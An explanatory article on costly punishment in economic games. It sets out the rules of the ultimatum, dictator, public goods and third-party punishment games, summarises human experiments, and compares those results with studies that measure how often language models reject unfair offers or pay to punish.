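# Costly punishment and retaliation by language models in economic games

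## The games, the human results and how a model is made to play

In economic games, costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's. For example, one player has 10 dollars to divide and offers a second player 2 dollars. The second player can accept the offer or refuse it, and if they refuse, both players get nothing. Refusing therefore costs the second player 2 dollars and the first player 8.

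Many people do refuse. Economists have run this experiment and related ones since the early 1980s, and researchers now put language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, in the same position and count how often they punish. Some studies find that models punish much as people do, while others find them harsher or gentler, and some find that the wording of the prompt determines the result. This section starts with the rules because the games let players do different things, so a count of punishments can mean something different in each.

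### Two players and an observer

In the ultimatum game, which the economist Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder accepts, both get the suggested shares. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. The game ends after this response. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero. A self-interested proposer who foresees this would offer the smallest amount possible, so with 10 dollars split in whole dollars, the proposer would keep 9 and offer 1. Some experimenters show the responder a single offer. Others ask for the smallest share the responder would accept, called the minimum acceptable offer, which tells them how the responder would treat every offer.

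Punishment in this game gets cheaper for the responder as offers get smaller. Refusing 4 dollars out of 10 costs the proposer 6 dollars, or 1.50 for every dollar the responder gives up. Refusing 2 dollars costs the proposer 4 dollars for every dollar the responder gives up, and refusing 1 dollar costs the proposer 9. Responders may therefore reject low offers more often partly because punishment is cheaper, and not only because they object to those offers more strongly.

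In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other must accept the division. The second player cannot punish the first, so the game isolates generosity. A purely self-interested divider gives nothing, and fear of rejection cannot explain any gift. Experimenters often run the dictator and ultimatum games side by side for this reason. A player who offers 5 dollars in the ultimatum game but gives 2 in the dictator game apparently offered the other 3 to avoid rejection.

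Rejecting an ultimatum offer is second-party punishment, in which the wronged player does the punishing. The responder can only accept the offer or cancel the whole deal. Other designs add a separate step in which the wronged player can pay to reduce the offender's earnings, so the experimenter can measure how severely players punish as well as how often. In third-party punishment, an observer who has not been harmed pays to punish. For example, an observer with 50 points might watch a dictator keep all of 100 points. If each point spent removes 3 from the dictator, the observer can spend 20 to remove 60. The observer gains nothing from this and will not meet the dictator again, so a purely self-interested observer would never spend a point.

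### The public goods game with a punishment stage

Public goods games move the conflict into a group. Each of N players receives an endowment e and puts some part of it, c, into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m and divides the result equally among all the players, whatever each of them put in. A player's payoff is

(e − c) + m × (sum of all contributions) ÷ N

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this form to test language models in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, and the arithmetic is the same in the classic experiments on people. The factor m is greater than 1, so the group gains from every token put in the pot, but smaller than N, so the contributor gets back less than the token they put in. With four players and a factor of 1.6, one token becomes 1.6 tokens, of which the contributor receives 0.4. An individual therefore always earns more by keeping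 everything, and a player who does so while still taking a share of the pot is called a free rider.

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and whatever they contribute to a shared pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among them. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and each player receives 24. The contributors end with 24 tokens each and the free rider with 44. Each player would have ended with 32 if all four had contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody had contributed.

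The game with punishment adds a stage in which players see one another's contributions and may buy punishment points. Each point costs the buyer 1 token and removes 3 from the target. Free riding earned the fourth player 12 tokens more than contributing would have, so four points in total cancel the advantage, and a fifth leaves the free rider worse off than if they had contributed. If each contributor buys two points, the contributors fall to 22 tokens each. The free rider loses 18 and falls to 26, which is less than the 32 that contributing would have brought but still more than the contributors have. If each contributor buys a third point, the contributors end with 21 tokens each and the free rider with 17.

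A self-interested player would not buy punishment points in the last round, because they cost money and bring nothing back. Everyone can work this out, so nobody fears punishment in that round and nobody contributes. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. The prediction is therefore zero contributions and zero punishment in every round, as if the punishment stage did not exist. Contributors are also tempted to leave the punishing to others, since they then keep the full 24 tokens and still benefit from the better behaviour that follows. Economists call this a second-order dilemma, because enforcing cooperation is itself a public good.

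The price and effect of a punishment point vary between studies. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' version, players begin each round by choosing between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not. Members of the sanctioning group receive 20 extra tokens, which they may keep, spend on punishment that takes 3 tokens from the target for each token spent, or spend on rewards that give the recipient 1 token for each token spent. The best-known human experiment, in Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), offered no rewards. Each point removed 10 percent of the target's earnings from the first stage, and the price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. If a model in one design punishes more or less than people in the other, the gap could therefore reflect the different prices as well as differences between the players.

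### Inequity aversion and the rejection threshold

If people refuse money, the self-interested model is wrong about them, and economists wanted something to put in its place. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, asked whether one simple principle could explain why people exploit their advantages in competitive markets but not in two-person bargaining, and why they pay to punish free riders. Their answer was that some people care about equity. In the two-player version a player values an outcome as

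own payoff − a × (how far behind the other player) − b × (how far ahead of the other player)

where only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. The number a is the dislike of being behind and b the dislike of being ahead. A player with both at zero is the self-interested player of the textbook. Together they measure inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs expressed as the money a player gives up to avoid them.

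The rejection rule follows in a few lines. Set the total at 1 and let the responder's share be s, less than a half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth s − a(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both at zero, with no money and no gap, and is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects when s − a(1 − 2s) is below zero. Gathering the terms in s gives s(1 + 2a) < a, or

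s < a ÷ (1 + 2a)

With a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25 percent, so the responder rejects 2 dollars out of 10 but accepts 3. With a = 1, the threshold is one third. The threshold stays below one half however large a becomes, so no such responder rejects an equal split. Under this rule, a responder who rejects 2 dollars out of 10 must have an a above one third.

The same aversion to being behind can lead a player to punish in one game and not in another. Suppose a player who is behind one opponent can spend 1 token to remove 3 of the opponent's. This narrows the gap by 2, so it is worth doing only if a, the strength of the aversion, exceeds 0.5. A player with a = 0.4 will reject ultimatum offers below 22 percent but will not pay for this deduction. For groups, Fehr and Schmidt average the gaps over all the other players, which gives a lone punisher even less reason to punish. A model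 that rejects low offers but declines to fine free riders is therefore not necessarily inconsistent.

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and put the mean value of a in people at 0.467, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. A responder with a = 0.467 would reject offers below about 24 percent of the total, and the ends of the interval correspond to thresholds of about 19 and 28 percent. The mean for b was 0.331.

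A study's conclusion about a model can depend on which human estimate it uses for comparison. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated a at about 0.454 for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. They judged this substantially below the human level, which they took to be 0.6 to 1.0, but it is close to the pooled mean of 0.467. A more serious problem is that the estimate conflicts with the model's reported behaviour. Gemma accepted any positive offer, whereas a responder with a = 0.454 should refuse 1 or 2 dollars out of 10. Accepting 1 dollar out of 10 implies an a of at most 0.125. The coarse stakes may partly explain the mismatch. They ranged from 2 to 10 in whole units, and in a pot of 3 the lowest positive offer is already a third of the money, which even a responder with a = 1 would accept. When a study reports both an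 estimate of a and raw acceptance rates, the acceptance rates are the safer evidence.

### What people do

Human proposers in the ultimatum game mostly offer about half, and responders almost always accept that. Responders often reject offers below 30 percent, according to the literature summary in *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish, 2022). They reject low offers more often when experimenters first put them in a bad mood, typically with a film clip or by asking them to recall something unpleasant, and less often when experimenters put them in a good mood. Most early evidence on costly punishment came from students in industrialised countries. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues gave this as their reason for running experiments in 15 diverse populations in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*.

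The standard reference for group games is the experiment by Fehr and Gächter, who brought 112 students to a laboratory in Zurich in early 1996. Groups of four played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without, and each player received 20 tokens per round. Some players stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a newly drawn group every round and so had little to gain from changing anyone's future behaviour. Contributions appeared on screen in shuffled order, so nobody could build a reputation or target a particular player from one round to the next.

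Punishment greatly increased contributions. In the stable groups, average contributions fell to 3.2 tokens by the final round without punishment and rose to 18.2 with it. Self-interested players have no reason to contribute or punish in the final round, yet 82.5 percent of players in the stable groups contributed everything they had when punishment was available. When it was not, 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing. The further a player's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more punishment points that player received. In the stable groups, players who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others received 6.8 points on average. In 89 percent of cases in these groups, a punished player who had held something back contributed more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average.

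Punishment takes money from both the punisher and the punished, so higher contributions do not always mean higher earnings. In the early rounds, groups with punishment earned less than groups without it. With punishment, stable groups earned more from the fourth round on, but changing groups did so only in the last two rounds. A study of three or four rounds could therefore record the costs of punishment and miss the gains.

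Punishment is aimed less reliably at free riders in some cities than in Zurich. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, using fixed groups of four and letting players spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player. Punishment of free riders was broadly similar across cities, but antisocial punishment varied. This is costly punishment aimed at players who contributed much rather than at those who contributed little. Herrmann and colleagues counted any punishment of someone who had given at least as much as the punisher. They found very little of it in Boston and Melbourne, while people in Muscat and Athens punished generous players about as hard as they punished free riders.

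Punishment raised cooperation with at least weak statistical significance in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The more antisocial punishment a city's students handed out, the less they contributed on average (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge is one likely cause, since across all the cities players who had been punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. Antisocial punishment was also harsher where the rule of law was weak and where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. These correlations across 16 student samples do not establish that weak institutions cause the behaviour. Because the results varied so much between cities, it is hard to say that a model punishes "like a human" without specifying which humans.

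*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports an experiment, run with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, in which 84 participants chose before each of 30 rounds between a sanctioning group, which had rewards and punishments, and a group with neither. At first only 36.9 percent chose the sanctioning group, and they earned an average of 38.1 in the first round, against 44.4 in the other group. A minority of committed cooperators still punished free riders heavily. From the fifth round, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders in the other group. Participants began to switch, and by the end 92.9 percent had chosen the sanctioning group. Most newcomers began punishing as soon as they arrived. Over the whole experiment, participants assigned 1.66 punishment points for every reward point. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their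 design for language models on this experiment, so these figures are the human results against which to compare their models.

The original study had only seven groups in a single laboratory. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five of the seven laboratories met every preregistered criterion. In Oxford and Warsaw, the sanctioning groups did not earn significantly more than the others, and in Oxford only 63.9 percent of participants chose sanctions in the last round. The pandemic forced the team to drop planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi. The result is therefore well supported in Europe but remains an open question elsewhere, which matters given what Herrmann and colleagues found.

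Average contributions out of 20 tokens, over all rounds, in these experiments:

| Experiment | Players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter | Zurich, same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fehr and Gächter | Zurich, new group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
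| Herrmann and colleagues | Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Gürerk | Players choose their group | 2.9 | 18.3 |

The gap in the last row reflects both the effect of punishment and differences between the people who chose each group. Gürerk's participants chose their own group, and those who chose the sanctioning group in the first round were already more generous.

### How a language model takes a turn

To have a language model play a game, the experimenter writes a prompt that describes the rules, the stakes, the model's role and what has happened so far, and asks for a decision. A program extracts the decision from the reply, calculates the payoffs and adds them to the next prompt. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. The experimenters gave each copy the rules, its own decisions and reasoning from the previous five rounds, and anonymous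 data on what the others had done, then asked it to make a choice and justify it. A model used this way has no memory between turns beyond what the prompt contains. For a one-shot game, the experimenter starts a new conversation each time. In a longer game, the amount of history in the prompt limits which strategies are possible, because the model cannot respond to a betrayal that the prompt no longer includes.

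The prompt usually also omits a goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately did not tell their models to earn as much as possible or to help the group. People in a laboratory need no such instruction because their tokens are exchanged for cash. The Zurich students took home an average of 41 Swiss francs, about 32 US dollars at the time. A model can't spend its points, and the "cost" of its punishment is only a number in the prompt. The self-interested prediction for people rests on the safe assumption that they want money, but for a model it depends on an assumption about what the model is trying to do. Inferring a model's motives from its choices is therefore harder than counting how often it makes them.

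A model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely option. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged; at other settings it raises each to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose a model replies with a single word and, at temperature 1, accepts an offer 80 percent of the time and rejects it 20 percent of the time. It would reject about 6 percent of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 33 percent at temperature 2, and its rejection rate would approach zero as the temperature did. Two teams could therefore test the same model on the same offer and report different rejection rates because they used different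 temperatures.

Researchers therefore sample repeatedly, but the number of runs varies. Corazzini and colleagues ran each version of their game 100 times at temperature 1. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran each of theirs 10 times with a stake of 10 dollars. A model that rejects an offer one time in five will show no rejections in about one of every nine batches of 10 runs. With 100 runs, the measured rate will usually fall between 12 and 28 percent. More runs reduce that error, but they all sample the same model. A 20 percent rejection rate among people typically means that some people reject and others do not, while the same rate from a model describes how one model's answers to one prompt vary.

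A game's name can also be misleading. Yadav and colleagues call theirs an ultimatum game, but it allows up to five rounds of offers before both players get nothing. A player who rejects the first offer may just be haggling for a better one, so that rejection is weak evidence of a willingness to lose money in order to hurt someone. A rejection is costly punishment only in the final round, when the player who rejects is certain to lose the money offered.

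Finally, language models differ in how they were trained. A base model has learned only to continue text. Asked whether it accepts 2 dollars, it may continue with another question or a page of a textbook, so an experimenter has to write a passage whose natural next word is the decision and compare the probabilities of "accept" and "reject". An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, and it will usually just answer. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is the most direct way to see how the further training changed its readiness to punish. A reasoning model has been trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, whereas an ordinary model can be prompted to think step by step without that training. Yadav and colleagues tested both reasoning models and step-by-step prompting.

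Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared four ordinary instruction-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, with OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues tested models from much the same generation. All these models are well behind those in use in December 2026, and the punishment rates measured on them may not hold for newer models.

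## The view that models reject unfair offers much as people do

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and people often write about fairness, grudges and bad deals. Many researchers therefore expect a model to treat an unfair offer much as a person would. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), a paper on bargaining between AI agents, summarises earlier studies as showing that models reject low offers, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximisers. It adds that how closely models match people varies with the model and the prompt.

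The ultimatum game can test this view in both roles. If the view is right, models acting as responders should refuse low offers and accept fair ones, with roughly the same cutoff as people. As proposers, they should expect refusals and so offer more than they would in a dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. An early model did place the cutoff about where people do when researchers asked it to predict other people's choices. When newer models answer for themselves, they mostly accept lower offers than people do. In the largest comparison, only about half of the models offer more when the other player can refuse.

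### Predicting what a person would do

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023, first released in 2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai asked whether a model could simulate a whole sample of participants. They wrote short scenes, such as one in which Mr. Wagner has 10 dollars and offers Ms. Huang 4, and stopped each scene just before the responder's decision. If the model gave "accept" a probability of 0.7 as the next word, they counted that as 70 percent of simulated people accepting. They ran every whole-dollar offer from 0 to 10 with 10,000 pairs of names.

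The largest of the five models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to the results of human experiments. It predicted that people would almost always accept half the money or more and would rarely accept $0 or $1. The smaller models predicted about the same acceptance rate for every offer, even though they had also learned from human text. A model therefore had to be fairly capable, not just trained on human text, to learn which offers people refuse.

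The average was human-like, but the simulated people differed widely. The model predicted that a woman would accept 2 dollars from a man about 20 percent of the time, and that a man would accept the same offer from a woman about 60 percent of the time. Some human studies report that men are more accepting of offers from women, but Aher and colleagues note that findings on gender are inconsistent.

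This experiment measured what the model predicted about Ms. Huang, and a model that predicts people will refuse 1 dollar may still accept it itself. The ultimatum game is also among the best-known experiments in economics, and Aher and colleagues accept that their models were almost certainly trained on descriptions of it. They guarded against this in their other three experiments by writing new material, such as their own general-knowledge questions, but did not do so for the ultimatum game.

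### Asking chatbots for their own minimum

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 a 100-dollar ultimatum game and asked for the smallest offer each would accept. Each model played each role 30 times. They compared the models with records of 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played such games on a teaching platform.

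The lowest offer GPT-4 would accept was most often 1 dollar, with a second cluster of answers at 50. Fewer than a fifth of the people would accept 1 dollar, and their most common minimum was close to 50. Mei and colleagues nevertheless concluded that GPT-4 was hard to tell from a person in this role. Their test draws one answer from the model and one from the human records, then checks which is more common among people. The test ignores the spread of answers. As Mei and colleagues point out, a model that always gave the most common human answer would win or tie every time.

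Their payoff figures allow a more useful comparison, because an accepted offer pays the two players 100 dollars between them and a rejected one pays nothing, so the average combined payoff in dollars equals the acceptance rate in percent. Of offers drawn from the human records, human responders would accept about 69 percent, GPT-3.5 75 percent and GPT-4 77 percent. With only 30 answers per model, the standard error is more than 4 percentage points, so these models may well have refused about as often as people. The same calculation shows that about 8 percent of the people would have refused an equal split. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, nobody would do this, so the human records probably include some mistakes or misunderstandings.

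*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with models available in July 2024, found less agreement. It collected 50 answers per model in the same games. As responders, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B demanded an equal split, a later version of GPT-4 moved closer to accepting anything, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely passed the Turing test. Across all the games, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, one of the two oldest models in the study, had the most human-like spread of answers. Aher and colleagues had found that larger models matched people better, but the improvement did not continue among these later chatbots.

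Evidence about mood also supports the view. People in a bad mood reject more low offers, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a shift in the same direction for most of the models tested. The researchers first induced sadness or disgust in the model, then asked in neutral wording for a one-word decision on a range of unfair splits. A model is less likely to shift in the same direction as people by chance than to match their average rejection rate by chance. However, the human studies of mood date from 2007 and 2010, so their results may also have been in the models' training data.

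### Six models, four stakes and two kinds of opponent

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, ran the most detailed recent test of responders. They used pots of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. They generally ran each of the 16 combinations 50 times in each role. As a responder, the model stated the lowest share it would accept, as a number between 0 and 1, and gave a reason. The prompts assigned no personality.

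Araujo and Uhlig expected two patterns. In the first, which they call Spock mode after the logical *Star Trek* character, a proposer keeps nearly everything and a responder accepts nearly any offer. In the second, human mode, proposers share and responders reject low offers. They suggest human mode may come from training on human text. They also found a third pattern, altruistic mode, in which a proposer gives away well over half.

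The table gives each model's results as a percentage of the pot. The figures for pots of 10 and 10,000 dollars are values implied by Araujo and Uhlig's regressions of the minimum on pot size.

| Model | Average minimum accepted | Minimum at $10 | Minimum at $10,000 | Average offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.5 | 23.7 | 3.8 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8 | 20.4 | 3.1 | 23.2 |
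| GPT-5 mini | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 5.9 | 14.1 | 44.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 62.3 |

The DeepSeek and Gemma models fit the view best. With 10 dollars at stake, the lowest offers they accept are 24 and 20 percent of the pot, close to the threshold of about 24 percent that the pooled human estimates imply. With 10,000 dollars at stake, that minimum falls below 4 percent. In an experiment with very high stakes in villages in northeast India, Andersen and colleagues (2011) found that people also rejected low offers less often as the pot grew.

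The other four models don't behave like people in any simple way. GPT-5 mini would accept about 2 cents out of 10 dollars. Mistral requires nearly half at all stakes, although its answers vary a lot. Llama 3.2 requires at least half, except when it plays for itself against another AI, where it accepts very little, so almost none of its answers are near its average of 36 percent. When Llama 3.3 plays for itself against another AI, its estimated minimum rises from 2 percent of 10 dollars to 53 percent of 10,000, the opposite of what people do. In every other pairing it stays below 8 percent. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models in the responder's seat generally lean towards Spock mode, with exceptions.

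Models treat human and AI opponents differently, but the direction of the difference varies by model. When the proposer is a human instead of an AI, the minimum acceptable offer is about 6 percentage points higher for the DeepSeek model and about 13 higher for Llama 3.2, but about 15 lower for Llama 3.3. As proposers, four of the six models offer more to a human than to an AI, while Gemma offers a human about 24 points less.

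A proposer that could predict human-like refusals should at least predict its own, but the DeepSeek model does not do so at any stake. When it advises a person who is facing an AI, it always recommends offering 10 percent. If it were the AI receiving the offer, it would demand between 13 and 27 percent, depending on the stake. It would therefore reject every offer it recommends, and Araujo and Uhlig calculate that the person it advises would lose all the money they could have earned.

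### The reasons models give

Araujo and Uhlig also read the models' explanations, mainly those they gave as proposers, and sorted them by mode. In Spock mode, a model reasons backwards from the responder's decision. GPT-5 mini, for instance, argued that offering 1 percent was best because a rational responder accepts anything above zero. In human mode, a model appeals to fairness. In altruistic mode, it treats rejection as the main danger and gives money away to avoid it. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI.

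The explanations for generous offers mostly present fairness as a way to get an offer accepted. This supports the part of the view that models have learned that people refuse unfair offers, but it is weaker evidence that the models would refuse such offers themselves. Some explanations also contain mistakes about the game, such as calling it zero-sum or recommending tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated play, when there is only one round.

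A model may give a human-like answer only because it has read about this experiment. Araujo and Uhlig call this possibility parrot mode and concluded from the models' explanations that it plays little or no role. But they also warn that an explanation does not reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. If so, a model could draw on published results without mentioning them.

At least one model's written reasoning does refer to the research. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reproduces two passages that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before choosing an offer. Both name the ultimatum game, although the prompt did not. In one, the model wrote that it recalled "from studies that people don't always act purely rationally" and that people often reject offers below 20 percent, then offered 5 of 20 rupees.

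Supporters of the view can reply that a model would learn human behaviour by reading about it. This is a fair reply for the ultimatum game. But a model that had learned only the published results would have nothing to copy in situations that do not resemble a famous experiment.

### Models that accept almost anything

The main evidence against the view comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), who compared models directly with human responders in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, using the 100-dollar game and the human records from Mei and colleagues. They tested 2024 and early 2025 versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and collected 100 valid answers from each without assigning a persona. Every model except DeepSeek-V3 would accept significantly less than the human responders. GPT-4o set its minimum at 1 dollar in all 100 runs.

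GPT-4o nevertheless passed the Turing test in every game, including this one. A responder that never refuses a dollar can count as human-like by that measure, because a fair number of people do the same. A reported "pass" as human is therefore weak evidence of how often a model punishes.

The comparison also depends on which human benchmark is used. A model that would accept no less than 30 percent would look lenient next to these students, whose most common minimum was close to half, but strict next to the 24 percent that the pooled estimates imply. The choice of benchmark could affect Wang and colleagues' result for the two small models, Llama and Qwen, but it does not affect the result for GPT-4o, since 1 dollar is far below both benchmarks.

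OpenAI's models appear to have become more accepting of low offers over time. GPT-4 most often asked for 1 dollar in early 2023, GPT-4o always did in Wang and colleagues' test, and GPT-5 mini asked for a fraction of a percent in Araujo and Uhlig's. The prompts differed and GPT-5 mini is a small model, so these results only suggest a trend. All of these models learned from human text, and if that text determined how a responder behaves, they should not differ this much from people or from Llama 3.1 405B, which demanded half.

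How researchers ask for an answer may also matter. Mei, Araujo, Wang and their respective co-authors all asked models for the lowest offer they would accept, which a model can state without rejecting an actual offer. Corazzini and colleagues instead had the model accept or reject specific offers, and defined its threshold as the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time. Wang and colleagues also found that personas changed the responder's minimum more often than any other choice they studied.

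### Dictator offers as a control

Comparing a model's offers in the ultimatum game with what it gives in the dictator game shows whether it expects punishment. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 typically offered more in the ultimatum game, as people do. GPT-4 offered 50 dollars in both games, which is hard to interpret because a proposer who already gives half has little reason to offer more, even if it expects punishment.

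Polachek and colleagues made this comparison for ten models, using data from February 2025 to January 2026. They took their ultimatum game instructions from the Indian village experiment, which had used pots of 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a pot of 200,000. They also adapted them for the dictator game. Each model made 300 decisions per game at each stake, and in half of these the model was told in the prompt that it already had 493 rupees.

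The table shows the average share offered in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, minus the average share given in the dictator game, in percentage points. Polachek and colleagues call two of the models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the table calls them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 because the version names in the paper's appendix belong to those models.

| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
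|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2 | +18 | +19 | +15 | −6 |
| GPT-5 | +4 | +6 | +30 | +15 | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +10 | +12 | +12 | +24 | +17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +6 | +3 | +4 | +3 | +2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 | +27 | +6 | +13 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −12 | −10 | +20 | −5 | −15 |
| GPT-4 | −32 | −30 | −18 | −22 | −29 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −11 | −5 | −19 | −10 |
| Kimi K1.5 | −20 | −47 | −12 | −44 | −25 |
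| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | −13 | −11 | 0 | −2 |

Polachek and colleagues count the first five models as strategic and conclude that the other five fail to distinguish a game with possible retaliation from one without it. Three of the four models that the team tested from November 2025 onwards show the expected gap between the two games, compared with two of the six older ones. DeepSeek-R1, the clearest case, gives almost nothing as a dictator, offers a little more when the responder can refuse, and discusses in its reasoning how little it can offer without being turned down.

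If fear of rejection drove the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers, the gap should shrink as the stakes rise, because people refuse large sums less often. Only DeepSeek-R1 comes near this pattern, and its gap is small throughout. GPT-5's gap goes from 4 points to 30 and back to 1, mostly because its dictator offers change. It gives 46 percent of 20 rupees, 13 percent of 2,000 and 47 percent of 200,000, while its ultimatum offers stay between 42 and 50 percent. That looks more like erratic generosity than a changing estimate of the risk of rejection. The villagers' ultimatum offers fell steadily, from 24 percent at the lowest stake to 12 percent at 20,000 rupees. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers also fell at every step, and it started at 6 percent.

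The negative gaps may have another cause. Andersen and colleagues wrote their instructions to draw out low offers, and both prompts state that the proposer keeps the most money by offering the minimum. The ultimatum prompt adds that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, which implies that the proposer need not worry about rejection. A model that followed this reasoning would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the rules. GPT-4's offers fit this explanation. It gave nearly half as a dictator in both studies, but its ultimatum offer was half in Mei and colleagues' experiment and only 17 to 32 percent under Andersen and colleagues' instructions.

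Small changes in wording can also shift results by as much as the effect the control is meant to detect. When Polachek and colleagues added a second reminder to respond as a human would, Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers rose by an estimated 30 points, about the size of its average gap.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers differ even more between studies. In Xie and colleagues' ultimatum game, many of its offers were 90 to 99 dollars out of 100, which the researchers took as a sign of altruism. Under the village instructions, its average offer never exceeded 6 percent. The advice to offer the minimum may explain the difference. The model may also have sometimes written down the amount it meant to keep in the earlier study, in which case its real offers were 1 to 10 dollars and the two studies roughly agree.

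## The view that models punish more readily than people

In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four models as observers of splits between strangers in a third-party punishment game. All four punished unequal splits more than twice as often as people did. By contrast, several models accept almost any offer when they are responders in the ultimatum game.

### An observer with 10 points

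In this game two players earn 30 points together. The first player decides how to divide them, from an equal 15–15 split to a 20–10 split in their own favour, and the second must accept. An observer with 10 points can either keep them all or pay that round's price, between 0 and 9 points, to cut the first player's earnings to zero. Neither choice changes the second player's share. Each participant played 60 rounds, one for every combination of the six splits and ten prices, with a new pair of players each time.

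Punishment takes all of the first player's points, and the observer can't choose a smaller fine. Punishing a 16 to 14 split takes 16 points from someone who kept one more than an equal share, and it widens the gap between the two players from 2 points to 14. Even at 20 to 10 the gap stays at 10, so punishment never brings the two closer together. Inequity aversion therefore explains little of the punishment. An observer with the average human dislike of having less or more than others, as estimated by Nunnari and Pozzi, would punish only splits of 18 to 12 or worse, and only when punishing is free. Anyone who pays to punish in this game probably objects to what the first player did as well as to the resulting payoffs.

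The human participants were 1,017 Chinese adults with an average age of about 24. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so even the most expensive punishment cost them less than a tenth of a yuan. Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1, in versions released between January 2024 and May 2025. Of these, o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models. They ran all four models in June and July 2025, at temperature 1.

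They also wrote a persona for every human participant, giving the person's age, gender, home city and scores on traits such as depression and sensitivity to injustice. They told each model to forget it was an AI and act as that person. The study's 4,068 "agents" are only four models, each playing 1,017 personas. The agents built on DeepSeek-V3 varied little in how often they punished, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 21 among people.

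### How often they punished, and at what price

The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each group punished. The figures are averages implied by Wu and colleagues' regression coefficients. The last two columns cover only unequal splits.

| Group | Equal split | 16 to 14 | 20 to 10 | All unequal splits | Punishing is free | Punishing costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 15 | 57 | 40 | 71 | 19 |
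| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 83 | 99 | 92 | 86 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 65 | 90 | 82 | 99 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 92 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
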